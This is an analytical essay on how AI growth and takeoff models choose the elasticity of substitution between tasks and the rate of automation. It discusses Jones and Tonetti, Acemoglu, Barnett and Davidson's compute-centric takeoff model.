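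Oberfield and Raval test this explanation in US manufacturing, where labour's share of income fell from about 73% in 1970 to 55% in 2011, most steeply after 2000. They calculate how much of the fall came from changes in the relative cost of labour and capital, and attribute the rest to technical change, broadly defined to include offshoring. The contribution of relative costs hardly varied over the period, so it cannot explain why the decline sped up. Technical change alone would have reduced labour's share by 20 percentage points by 2010. That figure depends on their own estimate of σ, so the timing is the more persuasive part of their argument.

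### How far prices and quantities moved

All of these estimates come from firms' responses to fairly modest changes. Over the 34 years of Young's data, the capital–labour ratio in the US private sector grew about 1.8-fold, and wages grew about 1.4-fold relative to the cost of capital.

Even those totals overstate the variation used to estimate Young's σ, because the method removes each industry's average growth and each year's economy-wide change. This leaves yearly fluctuations in single industries, where growth in the capital–labour ratio typically differed from its expected rate by about 5 percentage points. Oberfield and Raval's main estimates depend on wage differences between places within one country, where every plant could buy much the same machines. AI growth models apply the resulting values to changes many times larger.

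## From a capital–labour elasticity to an elasticity between tasks

A task-based model requires the elasticity between tasks, which even a perfect estimate of the capital–labour elasticity would not provide. Suppose wages rise and a hotel wants to spend less on staff. It can wash towels more often, which machines do, and clean rooms less often, which people do. How far it shifts depends on the task elasticity, meaning how well more frequent towel washing makes up for less frequent room cleaning. Or it can buy robot vacuum cleaners, so that machines take over a task from people. Both responses raise capital per worker, and data on wages, workers and capital alone cannot separate them.

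### Why the measured value is an upper bound

Jones and Tonetti make this precise in the first proposition of their paper. They start with a long list of tasks, each done by whichever of capital or labour is cheaper, and show that total output follows a formula with only two inputs:

Y = [(B·K)^ρ + (A·L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This looks like an ordinary CES function of capital K and labour L, with the task elasticity σ in the exponent ρ. But B and A, the productivity of capital and of labour, depend on which tasks machines do:

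B = Z·M^(1/(σ − 1))  and  A = Z·H^(1/(σ − 1))

Z is general productivity. M is the sum of one term for each task that machines do, and H is the same sum for the tasks that people do. The term for a task is ψ^(σ − 1), where ψ (psi) is how much of that task one unit of capital or labour can do, adjusted for the task's importance. When a task passes from people to machines, M gains a term and H loses one. Since σ − 1 is negative, B falls and A rises.

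The next step is to work out how much capital per worker a firm wants. At the lowest cost, a machine task needs capital in proportion to r^(−σ)·ψ^(σ − 1), where r is the cost of a unit of capital. Adding up all the machine tasks gives r^(−σ)·M. The same sum for labour gives w^(−σ)·H, where w is the wage, and dividing one by the other gives:

K/L = (w/r)^σ · (M/H)

If w/r rises by 1% and no tasks move between people and machines, capital per worker rises by σ%. But a higher relative wage also makes machines the cheaper choice for some tasks that people used to do, which raises M/H. It gives firms no reason to move tasks from machines to people, so the measured elasticity is σ plus a term that is zero or positive. For this reason, Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe the formula as "not truly CES" in *Past Automation and Future AI*, their slides for a January 2026 talk.

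A very small amount of new automation opens a large gap. If machines are equally good at all the tasks they do, and people are equally good at all of theirs, M/H equals β/(1 − β), where β is the share of tasks that are automated. Suppose σ is 0.3, machines do half of all tasks, and relative wages rise by 10%.

| Extra tasks automated in response | Rise in capital per worker | Measured elasticity |
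|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 0.30 |
| 0.5% of all tasks | 5.0% | 0.51 |
| 1% of all tasks | 7.1% | 0.72 |
| 2% of all tasks | 11.5% | 1.14 |

The true task elasticity is 0.3 in every row, yet the measured values cover most of the range in the historical literature.

The measured elasticity can also change as automation proceeds. *AI and Scale* (2026) models computer vision (AI that interprets images) as a technology with a fixed training cost and a cost per use. It projects that, as compute prices fall, 23% of US firms, employing 60% of workers, will have automated by 2035. In the model, the elasticity between labour and AI drops from above one to below one as firms automate, so labour's share of income first falls and then recovers. An economist who measured the elasticity early and treated it as constant would wrongly predict that cheaper AI keeps lowering labour's share.

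The bound depends on the assumption that people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task. If every digger needs a driver, firms can hardly swap one for the other in digging, and the capital–labour elasticity could be lower than the task elasticity.

How a study treats automation also matters. Oberfield and Raval compare factories in high-wage and low-wage places, so their estimates include the effect of any tasks that high-wage factories have automated in response to wages. Young's method attributes much of that effect to changes in productivity, so Young's figures of 0.43 and 0.47 could be estimates of the task elasticity itself rather than upper bounds on it. But Young assumes that unexpected gains in the productivity of capital and of labour are unrelated, whereas automation lowers one and raises the other. It is hard to say which way this biases the result.

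### How the baseline fell

The upper bound doesn't determine how far below the published estimates σ should be, and Jones and Tonetti have revised their choice of σ repeatedly. The revisions are large enough to matter, because the gain calculated earlier from unlimited cognitive work is 50% at σ = 0.5 but 11% at σ = 0.2.

In the version of 15 January 2026, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5. They called this "a common choice in the task literature" and cited a 2022 paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo as an example. Common use by other modellers is weaker support than an estimate. They added that surveys, such as the meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues, typically find medians around 0.5. This version already included the upper-bound argument, from which they concluded that σ should be 0.5 or lower, so their baseline was the highest value the argument allowed.

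In the version of 29 March, Jones and Tonetti lowered σ to 0.3 without new evidence. They no longer cited Acemoglu and Restrepo for the value, and they now read the same meta-analysis, by Gechert and colleagues, as supporting a mean of 0.3. They quoted the same ranges from Oberfield and Raval and from Young as in January, but changed how much weight they put on the upper bound.

Both readings of the meta-analysis are imprecise. One treats its corrected average of 0.5 as a median, and the other treats its prediction of 0.3 for a best-practice study as a mean.

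Taken literally, the March argument also implies that the task elasticity should be below 0.3, if 0.3 is the best estimate of the capital–labour elasticity and that elasticity is an upper bound on it. A newer version, dated May 2026, reportedly uses 0.2. That would be consistent with the argument, but the argument gives no reason to prefer 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.25.

Jones and Tonetti's growth accounts may offer a better reason for a low value, though they don't present them that way. They calculate that labour's effective productivity, A, has grown by about 2.3% a year in US private business since 1950, and estimate that machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. By itself, automation at that rate adds 1.7/(1 − σ) per cent a year to A. At σ = 0.5 it adds 3.4%, which is more than A's total growth, so other influences on labour's productivity must have worsened by at least 0.9%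 a year. At σ = 0.3 it adds 2.4%, and the other influences need only have stayed roughly constant. At σ = 0.75 they would have had to worsen by at least 4.3% a year, which is very hard to believe.

This check is only as reliable as the 1.7% estimate. If machines took over tasks half as fast, σ = 0.5 would allow other improvements of up to 0.7% a year, which would remove the case against that value.

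Talks also sometimes use old values after newer papers have replaced them. On 1 May 2026, Jones told a Stanford audience that infinite software would make the United States just 2% richer, because an unlimited amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. That rule holds only at σ = 0.5, and at σ = 0.2 the gain is 0.5%.

Estimating the task elasticity directly would avoid having to infer it from the capital–labour elasticity, but it requires data that allow a precise estimate. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates a task elasticity of 1.17 with a standard error of 1.64. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 4.4, which includes every value that Jones and Tonetti have used or rejected.

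### The share of income paid to computers

Jones and Tonetti's second piece of evidence for a low σ doesn't rely on the capital–labour literature. In the late 1990s, the share of US private-business income that went to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3%. It has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. A σ below one predicts such a fall, and they suggest that this decline may be very informative about AI.

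The size of the fall supports their baseline less well than its direction does. If computers keep doing the same tasks, the ratio of computer income to all other income changes in proportion to the relative price of computing raised to the power 1 − σ. If that price fell to a tenth of its 2000 level by the end of the data, the decline in the share from 4.3% to 3.0% implies a σ of about 0.84. If the price fell to a hundredth, σ would be about 0.92. With a σ of 0.3, even the tenfold fall in price would have cut the share to 0.9%.

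Computers spread into new tasks, including shopping, navigation and photography. A σ of 0.3 fits the tenfold price fall if the tasks that computers do, weighted by importance, grew about three and a half times relative to all others. That doesn't seem absurd, but the income share doesn't confirm it. The 0.84 is also an upper bound, for the same reason as the capital–labour estimates.

The rise in the late 1990s needs the same explanation. Computing was getting cheaper then too, so with a fixed set of tasks the rising share would imply a σ above one. But if computers were taking over new tasks quickly enough, the rise is compatible with any σ below one. *Data-Driven Automation* has a more general version of this result, in which capital's share of income rises even when tasks are complements, because the spread of automation outweighs the effect of the falling cost of what machines already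 do. A share can therefore rise or fall at the same σ, depending on how many tasks machines take over.

Eden and Gaggl (2017) describe how US labour income has shifted from routine occupations, which information technology replaces fairly easily, to non-routine ones, which it complements. In their calibration, automation accounts for half of the decline in labour's share of income. A single elasticity between computers and labour would average over the two kinds of work, and its value would depend on how much routine work was left.

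The income series comes from official data published in 2024, so it misses most of the surge in spending on AI data centres. Jones was still showing the same chart in May 2026. A new rise in the share in more recent data would not refute a σ below one, just as the rise in the 1990s did not. A continued fall while AI took on many new tasks would be much stronger evidence for a low σ.

### How a high overall elasticity can hide a bottleneck

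Estimates of a task elasticity from historical data can also be too high, with values far above one. Barnett, who prefers an elasticity of about 10 between remote and in-person work, fitted a CES function to US data from 2008 onwards and got roughly 12. Most of the variation in those data comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when about a third of the workforce switched to working online. Output held up fairly well, so the two kinds of work look like very good substitutes.

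A reply to Barnett objects that the jobs that moved online were the easiest to do from home, so we learn little from them about the jobs that stayed in person. Government stimulus also supported output at the time.

A further problem, closely related to the upper bound, is that remote work replaced in-person work in the data, but no task made up for the lack of another. An accountant who starts working from a kitchen table is doing the same task in a different place. The pandemic mostly moved the boundary between remote and in-person tasks, just as automation moves the boundary between machines and people. An AI forecast depends instead on whether a huge amount of additional accounting could make up for a shortage of nursing or bricklaying.

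The reply's main argument, however, is that the elasticity might not stay at 10 even if that estimate is correct. In the earlier example of accountants and bricklayers, the overall elasticity is a weighted average of how easily customers switch between the trades and how easily each trade switches between remote and in-person work. The formula resembles Oberfield and Raval's for plants and industries.

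In the most restrictive version, accounting starts with 34% of spending. Remote work makes up 75% of costs in accounting and 25% in bricklaying. The elasticity between the trades is 44, and within each trade it is 0.01. The weight on switching between trades, which depends on how much their costs differ, works out at 0.23:

0.23 × 44 + 0.77 × 0.01 ≈ 10.1

As customers shift their spending to accounting, they have less left to switch, so the weight falls from 0.23 towards zero and the overall elasticity approaches 0.01.

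The supply of in-person labour limits output. Accounting uses only about 15% of that labour at the start, so if all of it moves into accounting, accounting output can grow about 6.8-fold, however much remote work is available. Accounting was 34% of the economy, and customers accept it as a near-perfect replacement for bricklaying, so total output rises to about 0.34 × 6.8, or 2.3 times its original level. With a constant elasticity of 10, a thousandfold rise in remote work would have increased output roughly 300-fold.

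This example proves that the problem can arise but doesn't estimate how serious it is. It assumes an elasticity of 44 between accounting and bricklaying, which is wildly unrealistic. In another version, the elasticity between the trades is 10, accounting is almost entirely remote, and bricklaying is almost entirely in-person. Output still grows about 50-fold, even with an elasticity of 0.01 within each trade. So the bottleneck may be mild or severe, and we can't tell which from an overall elasticity measured today.

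Barnett's cautious value of 0.5 has a weak basis too. It comes from a study of inflation policy in developing countries, which assumed an elasticity between food and other goods of 0.34 to 0.6 without much evidence. Food and other goods at least meet different wants, so this elasticity is closer to one between tasks than a capital–labour elasticity is. But it describes what consumers buy, and many bottlenecks arise inside production. Enghin Atalay's 2017 estimates of how easily US industries replace one purchased input with another are close to zero.

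Economists who model production in more detail therefore use several elasticities. A 2019 model by David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi sets the elasticity at 0.9 between the products of different industries that consumers buy, 0.5 between an industry's purchased inputs and its own capital and labour, and 0.001 between one purchased input and another. An AI growth model with a single σ uses one number in place of all of these. The right number depends on whether the scarce task produces something customers can do without, like a haircut, or a part that a product cannot work without, like a car's brakes.

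## Measuring how fast tasks were automated in the past

No statistical office counts tasks, so the automation rate is even harder to observe than the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti estimated it by asking a language model how much of the work had been automated, decade by decade, in several parts of the US economy.

If β is the share of tasks that are automated, the automation rate x over a long period is roughly the average yearly percentage fall in 1 − β, the share that people still do. In their results for private business, that share fell from 67% in 1950 to 45% in 1975, an average of 1.6% a year.

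| Period | Automated share, start and end | Yearly increase in β (percentage points) | Automation rate x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1975 | 33% to 55% | 0.9 | 1.6% |
| 1975–2000 | 55% to 72% | 0.7 | 1.9% |
| 2000–2023 | 72% to 81% | 0.4 | 1.7% |

The yearly increase in β more than halved, but x hardly changed because fewer tasks were left to automate. Over the whole period, x averaged 1.7% a year, a rate at which machines take over half of the remaining tasks about every 40 years.

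When few human tasks remain, small errors in β cause large errors in x. If machines did 76% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%, the rate since 2000 would be 0.7%. If they did 86%, it would be 3.0%.

### Using a language model as a historian

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the historical literature on each sector. They had considered hiring research assistants, but that would have been a huge job, and the assistants would have needed detailed rules to judge tasks consistently.

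The model first listed 150 essential tasks for each sector (the number in the published instructions for car making is 100). Each had to be a task that people could do in principle and that the industry already did in 1950. The instructions also included a warning not to leave out tasks that machines now do entirely, such as painting cars. The model then estimated what percentage of each task machines did in each of several years, usually a decade apart.

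The automated share, β, is the simple average of these percentages. For example, if machines did 100%, 50%, 10% and 0% of the work in a sector's four tasks, β would be 40%. Equal weights suit the model in Jones and Tonetti because its productivity terms already include each task's importance.

But the average depends on how finely the list divides the work. If the list split the fully automated task in this example into two, β would rise to 52% even though the factory had not changed. The list also leaves out kinds of work that did not exist in 1950. Jones and Tonetti treat these as new ways of doing old tasks, but if people do most of the new work, leaving it out probably makes automation look faster than it was.

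Estimates of β from different models can therefore be impossible to compare. *GATE* starts with 10% of tasks automated in 2025, based partly on spending on computing power. Jones and Tonetti count every kind of machine, including tractors, and get 81% for 2023.

Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic" and warn that the numbers may change. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Until then, the 1.7% comes without a margin of error. In their January slides, they mention Google's Gemini as a check but don't report how closely its answers agreed. In the instructions for car making, they ask what fraction of "farms" had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version.

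Automation rates in individual sectors range from 1.6% a year in retail to 4.2% in computers and electronics. Machines recently did more than 85% of the tasks in computers and electronics but only about half of those in retail. The rate in software rose substantially over time, although this sector also includes other kinds of publishing.

The data end in 2017 for most sectors and in 2023 for private business, so they reflect little of the recent progress in AI. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) argues that AI broke the old trend about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, but that the effect was still too small to show in these data.

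### Which tasks machines take over first

How much labour automation frees for other work depends on how many people did the automated tasks, as well as on the number of tasks. Suppose a company employs 100 people on ten tasks. Automating a task that employs 20 of them frees a fifth of the workforce, while automating one that employs five frees a twentieth. Jones and Tonetti have no data on how much labour newly automated tasks use, so they assume that these tasks use at least as much, on average, as the other tasks that people still do.

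They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution had millions of years to improve human walking, dexterity and vision, but did not prepare people for chess or difficult mathematics.

The paradox supports the assumption because tasks are complements. A company cannot skip a task that its workers are slow at, so it has to assign more workers to it. If machines are especially good at such tasks, companies will automate them first, which will free a lot of labour.

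The argument is plausible but has exceptions. Care work, for example, employs many people, but machines have taken over little of it. Jones and Tonetti say future research could test the assumption.

### How much faster machines improved than people

Jones and Tonetti can use x and σ to estimate how much faster machines improved than people at the tasks each did. In private business, with σ = 0.3, automation added at least 2.4% a year to labour's effective productivity, which grew by only 2.3% a year. That leaves at most −0.1% a year for everything else, which Jones and Tonetti call baseline growth. It includes people getting better at their tasks and general changes such as higher quality or a worse allocation of resources.

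The next step uses total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth that growth in the amounts of capital and labour does not explain:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 0.35, so the equation gives a gap between machines and people of (1.2 + 0.1)/0.35, or about 3.7 percentage points. Jones and Tonetti get 3.6 with unrounded data. This gap is a minimum, because if newly automated tasks used more labour than average, baseline growth would be lower and the gap wider.

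In computers and electronics, labour's effective productivity grew by 15.0% a year. Automation accounts for 6.0 points of this, which leaves 9.0% for baseline growth. TFP grew by 12.8% a year and capital's share averaged 0.41, so the gap is about 9.5 points.

The finding that people in private business hardly improved in 73 years is less odd than it may seem, because the official statistics already remove the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti also doubt that a graduate today without a computer is much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than one in 1950.

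### How much growth came from automation

In one sense, automation contributed nothing to TFP growth. A firm replaces a worker with a machine once the two cost the same, so if costs change smoothly, the switch itself saves nothing. Suppose a job costs £100 whether a worker or a machine does it. If the machine then gets 3.6% cheaper each year relative to the worker, the job costs about £49 after twenty years. That saving can be attributed to automation or to better machines, depending on how the terms are defined. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms, where the answer depends on how long Apple or Google counts as new.

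They therefore calculate how much slower TFP would have grown if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950. In this scenario, machines and people still improve at their historical rates. The tasks machines already did in 1950 become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero by 2023, compared with an actual share of 42%. As that share shrinks, the faster improvement of machines adds less and less to TFP growth. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87%.

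The scenario is artificial because it leaves out how inventors' incentives would have changed. If machines could not have taken over new tasks, more research would probably have gone into helping people do their own tasks, and the loss would have been smaller. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would shift, and present the scenario as an accounting exercise.

The table gives their results by sector. They freeze automation in 1950 for private business and agriculture, and in 1987 for the others.

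| Sector | Automation rate x | Gap between machines and people (points a year, minimum) | Share of TFP growth lost (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software and other publishing | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable, because losses have had less time to build up where the freeze starts in 1987. The 20% for computers is also a share of extremely fast growth, so it amounts to 2.5 percentage points a year, more than in any other sector.

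### Changing the elasticity or the automation rate

Jones and Tonetti repeat the calculation with other values of σ, and with an automation rate half as high. For private business, they get:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, x halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth (maximum) | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Gap between machines and people (minimum) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Share of TFP growth lost (minimum) | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

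A loss above 100% means that TFP would have fallen without further automation. At σ = 0.5, baseline growth is −0.9% a year, so only the spread of machines to new tasks kept TFP growing. If automation had stopped in 1950, TFP would have fallen by about 0.4% a year and been a quarter lower by 2023. Baseline growth is unlikely to have been that negative for 73 years, so the 134% loss probably means that σ or x is too high.

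Jones and Tonetti's headline results have already changed with σ. In January, using σ = 0.5, they reported that machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people across all sectors. By March, using σ = 0.3 and the same automation rates, that figure was 3 percentage points. According to a summary of their February talk, automation accounted for "around half" of past growth, which is closer to the results for single industries than to either estimate for private business.

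Halving x has an even larger effect. The gap between machines and people in private business nearly disappears. In software, the minimum gap becomes negative, so the data no longer show that machines improved faster than people there. Jones and Tonetti do not say how much freezing automation would reduce growth in this case, but the loss cannot exceed capital's share of income multiplied by the gap. For private business, that is 0.35 × 0.1, or about 0.04 percentage points a year, so the guaranteed loss falls from 87% of TFP growth to less than 5%.

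The rate would be half as high if machines did 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81% and the 1950 figure stayed the same. That would be a large error, but we can't rule it out, because the estimates come from a language model and have no reported margin of error. The gap would also shrink to 0.1 if x were right but newly automated tasks used only half as much labour as the average remaining task.

Errors in σ and x can offset each other, because the results depend mainly on x divided by 1 − σ. In the January slides, halving x with σ at 0.5 and setting σ to zero with x unchanged both give a gap of 1.2 points and a loss of 45%.

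### Inferring automation from factor shares

In *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024), Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu infer the share of tasks automated from US data on output per hour and labour's share of income since 1947, without judging individual tasks. In their model, more automation raises capital's share of income and better machines lower it, while both raise output. The two data series are therefore enough to calculate both the automated share and the average productivity of machines in each year.

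This works only because the model has no other source of growth. If labour's share of income is stable, all growth in output per hour must come from concentrating workers on fewer tasks, so the automation rate x equals (1 − σ) times that growth. With growth of 2% a year, x is 1% at their σ of 0.5 and would be 1.4% at a σ of 0.3.

Applying the same logic to the private-business data in Jones and Tonetti gives an x of about 1.6% at σ = 0.3, very close to the language model's estimate of 1.7%. But x would be 1.2% at σ = 0.5 and 2.1% at σ = 0.1, so factor shares cannot confirm the language model's estimate unless σ is already known.

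The level of automation also depends on the assumed starting value of the machine productivity index, which Jones and Liu set at 1.5. They multiply this by capital's share of income in the first year to get the starting value of β. If capital's share was 35%, β starts at about 53%, compared with the language model's 33% for 1950. A starting index of 2 would give 70%. The choice doesn't affect x, which depends only on growth in output per hour and changes in labour's share.

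To study sectors separately, Jones and Liu also need each sector's share of the economy's tasks. They estimate it by counting the categories in official industry classifications, which gives manufacturing 42% of tasks in 1987 and 35% in 2012. This method would exaggerate manufacturing's share if the classifications were more detailed for factories than for services. Jones and Liu describe these applications as illustrative.

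Jones and Tonetti find that machines improve quickly. This seems to contradict the method in Jones and Liu, which, according to Jones and Tonetti, shows little growth in the productivity of manufacturing machines since 1960. Part of the difference is that Jones and Tonetti measure improvement only on tasks that machines already do, while the average in Jones and Liu also includes newly automated tasks. Machines may be only just good enough to use on those new tasks, so the average can stay flat even if every existing machine gets better.

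### Forecasts that do not use a historical automation rate

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates the automated share from the tasks that current AI can affect, rather than by extrapolating a past rate. For small changes, TFP rises by roughly the affected tasks' share of total costs multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of total costs, TFP would rise by 0.75%, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Acemoglu's own forecast is also below 0.1 points a year.

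*AI and Growth* (2024), by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, questions some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrives at 0.7 points a year. It also compares AI with earlier technological revolutions. This comparison applies past productivity gains directly to AI, so it requires no estimate of the automated share.

The elasticity σ has little effect on Acemoglu's kind of calculation when the affected share and the savings are small. The disagreement is mostly about which tasks AI can affect and how much it saves on each. A forecast based on current AI covers only the tasks AI can affect now, so it becomes outdated as AI becomes able to do more. A forecast based on a historical rate allows for continued automation, but it assumes that AI will take over tasks about as fast as earlier machines did.

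## The borrowed values in a compute-centric takeoff model

In Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023, the pace at which AI takes over tasks depends on computing power rather than on an extrapolated past rate of automation. Computing power grows faster as AI does more of the research that improves it. But the model still needs elasticities to determine how much the tasks not yet automated slow overall progress, and these have a much weaker basis than its other inputs.

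### The feedback loop

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to readily automate 100%. AI could readily automate a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. Cognitive tasks include anything that people could do remotely or that the brain does, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. Each task's weight is its share of wages in 2020.

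What AI can do depends on the effective compute in the largest training run so far, which grows with better algorithms, cheaper computing power and higher spending. In Davidson's best guess, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run of 10^32 operations and all of them after 10^36, measured at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms. That is a ten-thousandfold gap, though he considers anything from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold plausible.

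At each short time step in the simulation, the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. AI then does those tasks in software research, hardware research and the production of goods and services. Better software and hardware increase effective compute directly, and a richer economy spends more on chips. This makes the next training run bigger, so AI can do more tasks. The extra compute also allows more copies of AI to run on the tasks it already does.

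The *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of the same work, compares takeoff with and without this feedback. In its best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts 14 years if only human investment drives progress and 5 years if AI also contributes. The feedback makes takeoff 1.7 to 4.5 times as fast across the five scenarios tested, and Davidson summarises the effect as about 2.5 times.

He also ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameter values. The median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, with 80% of results between 0.8 and 12.5 years, and the median date for full automation of cognitive tasks is 2043. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives medians of 3.6 years and 2045, presumably from another run.

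### How the forecasts have fared

The model's dates now look too late. In the model, investment speeds up at "wake-up", when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. Across the 10,000 simulations in the *Monte Carlo analysis*, the median date for wake-up is 2036, and it comes before mid-2026 in only a tenth of them. The surge in spending on AI data centres began well before mid-2026.

Software has also improved faster than Davidson assumed. He deliberately chose a cautious figure, with algorithms doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years, while *GATE* cites estimates of 9 to 16 months. He calculated that a less cautious assumption would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

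*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a technical note for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's work), cites more recent evidence. Measurements by the research group METR show that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months. The note also cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. AI fully automates software and hardware research by then in fewer than a tenth of Davidson's simulations.

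Davidson ran a second set of simulations in which full automation needs about 100,000 times less compute. The median date in that set is 2033, which now looks more plausible than the first set's median.

None of this is strong evidence about the elasticities, because a lower compute requirement or faster software progress would be enough to explain an earlier date. The forecast length of takeoff is also hard to check, because that would require measuring the share of tasks that AI could readily automate, and Davidson accepts that any such measurement would involve many arbitrary judgements.

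### Two kinds of bottleneck

The model has three CES functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In all three, cognitive tasks that AI cannot do yet can limit output. A shortage of inputs that cognitive work cannot replace can also limit it. In goods production and hardware research, this input is physical capital, such as factories and laboratory equipment. In software research, it is computing power for experiments.

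For the shortage of cognitive tasks, Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which is a σ of 0.67. He illustrates it with an economy that has no physical capital. Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. The people who did them move to the other half, which doubles the labour in each remaining task. If AIs do just enough to keep up, output doubles. If there are unlimited AIs, output rises a further fourfold, to eight times its original level. More generally, when AI does a fraction f of tasks, output rises by a factor between

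1/(1 − f)  and  [1/(1 − f)]^(1 − 1/ρ)

The exponent in the upper limit is 1/(1 − σ), which equals 3 when ρ is −0.5. The same exponent appears in the earlier formula for workers who move to the remaining tasks. The table gives both limits, with lower values of σ for comparison.

| Share of tasks automated | AIs only keep up | Unlimited AIs, σ = 0.3 | Unlimited AIs, σ = 0.5 | Unlimited AIs, σ = 0.67 |
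|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 7.2 | 16 | 64 |

The elasticity has no effect if AIs only keep pace with people, because every task then expands in the same proportion. It matters once AIs do far more work on the automated tasks than people do on the rest, which Davidson expects to happen quickly.

Physical capital adds a further limit. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold if capital and technology stayed the same. Davidson's summary gives limits of about sixfold for GDP and about a hundredfold for the pace of hardware research.

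The report assigns half of the income from goods production to capital and half to cognitive labour. With those shares, the earlier ceiling formula gives a σ of 0.67 for the fourfold limit and 0.72 for the sixfold one. In hardware research, where capital's share is 30%, a hundredfold limit implies a σ of 0.79.

At a σ of 0.3, by contrast, unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP by 35% and speed up hardware research by 68%. A modeller who used this value, which Jones and Tonetti chose in March 2026, would therefore conclude that unlimited AI researchers could not double the pace of hardware research without more equipment.

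### Where the values come from

The capital shares have some support in data. Labour receives about 65% of income in rich countries and about half worldwide. Davidson sets cognitive labour's share at half, reasoning that even manual jobs consist largely of thinking. For hardware research, he uses cost data for research in general, in which labour's share is between 65% and 90%, depending on how one classifies certain costs.

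The elasticities have less empirical support. Davidson calls the evidence on both kinds of bottleneck "weakly-relevant" and describes his limits, sixfold for goods and services and hundredfold for research, as a "wild guess". He bases the difference between them on a thought experiment in which the world's best minds are copied billions of times and run at a hundred times human speed. It seems to him that the copies could speed up research enormously but could not supply nearly as many extra goods and services with today's technology.

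Research plausibly depends less on equipment than manufacturing does, but the thought experiment cannot establish whether the limit for hardware research is 20-fold, 100-fold or 1,000-fold. Those limits correspond to σ values of 0.71, 0.79 and 0.85, which differ from each other less than most published estimates of the capital–labour elasticity do.

Davidson's values are near the top of the estimates in that literature. A σ of 0.79 is within Knoblach and colleagues' range of 0.45 to 0.87 but above the 0.5 to 0.7 that Oberfield and Raval found for manufacturing. If the capital–labour elasticity is an upper bound on the task elasticity, as Jones and Tonetti argue, a σ of 0.67 between tasks also looks high. Davidson could reply that research may differ from the factories and whole economies those studies cover. The studies provide no evidence on whether it does.

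His ρ also has to account for things that no historical study of substitution measures. The model's list of tasks is fixed, so to allow for new tasks, the *Takeoff speeds report* suggests lowering ρ if AI will be unable to do many of them and raising it if AI will make new ways of working possible. The model also leaves out manual labour and assigns every non-cognitive task to physical capital, so the elasticity between cognitive work and capital has to account for shortages of builders and nurses as well as machines.

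### Checking the model against past growth

Machines have already taken over more than 70% of the tasks people did in 1700 without causing explosive growth. Davidson answers this objection to task-based forecasts of very fast growth by pointing out that the automation took centuries. If machines take over 90% of tasks and keep up with people on each of them, everyone can work on the remaining 10%, and output per person rises tenfold. That is growth of 0.8% a year if it takes 300 years and 26% a year if it takes ten.

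The same tenfold rise spread over the last 150 years would be about 1.5% a year, not far below the US economy's usual 2% growth. Automation can therefore account for much of modern growth in a task model without unreasonable assumptions, which answers the objection that such models contradict history.

Past growth does not help to choose ρ, however, because several combinations of elasticity and automated share produce the same growth. If machines had become unlimited at the tasks they took over, output would rise tenfold once they had taken over 54% of tasks at a σ of 0.67, or 80% at a σ of 0.3. If they had only kept up with people, the share would be 90% at any σ. Distinguishing these cases requires separate measures of how much work machines took over and how much better they became at it, and the existing measures are rough.

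Past growth also has explanations other than automation, including better education and new products. The Full Takeoff Model has a separate trend in total factor productivity that continues regardless of AI. If earlier automation produced much of that trend, the model may count some automation twice, once in the trend and once as AI.

### How much the elasticity changes takeoff speed

Davidson ranked the model's parameters by how much takeoff speed changed when each one moved from a cautious to an aggressive value and the others stayed fixed. The compute needed for full automation had the largest effect, followed by the compute gap between partial and full automation. The next three included two parameters for how research effort turns into progress and one for how much easier research is to automate than other work. The elasticity between cognitive tasks in research came sixth.

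The ranking depends partly on how wide a range he gave each parameter, so ρ could have ranked higher with a wider range. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the exercise a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

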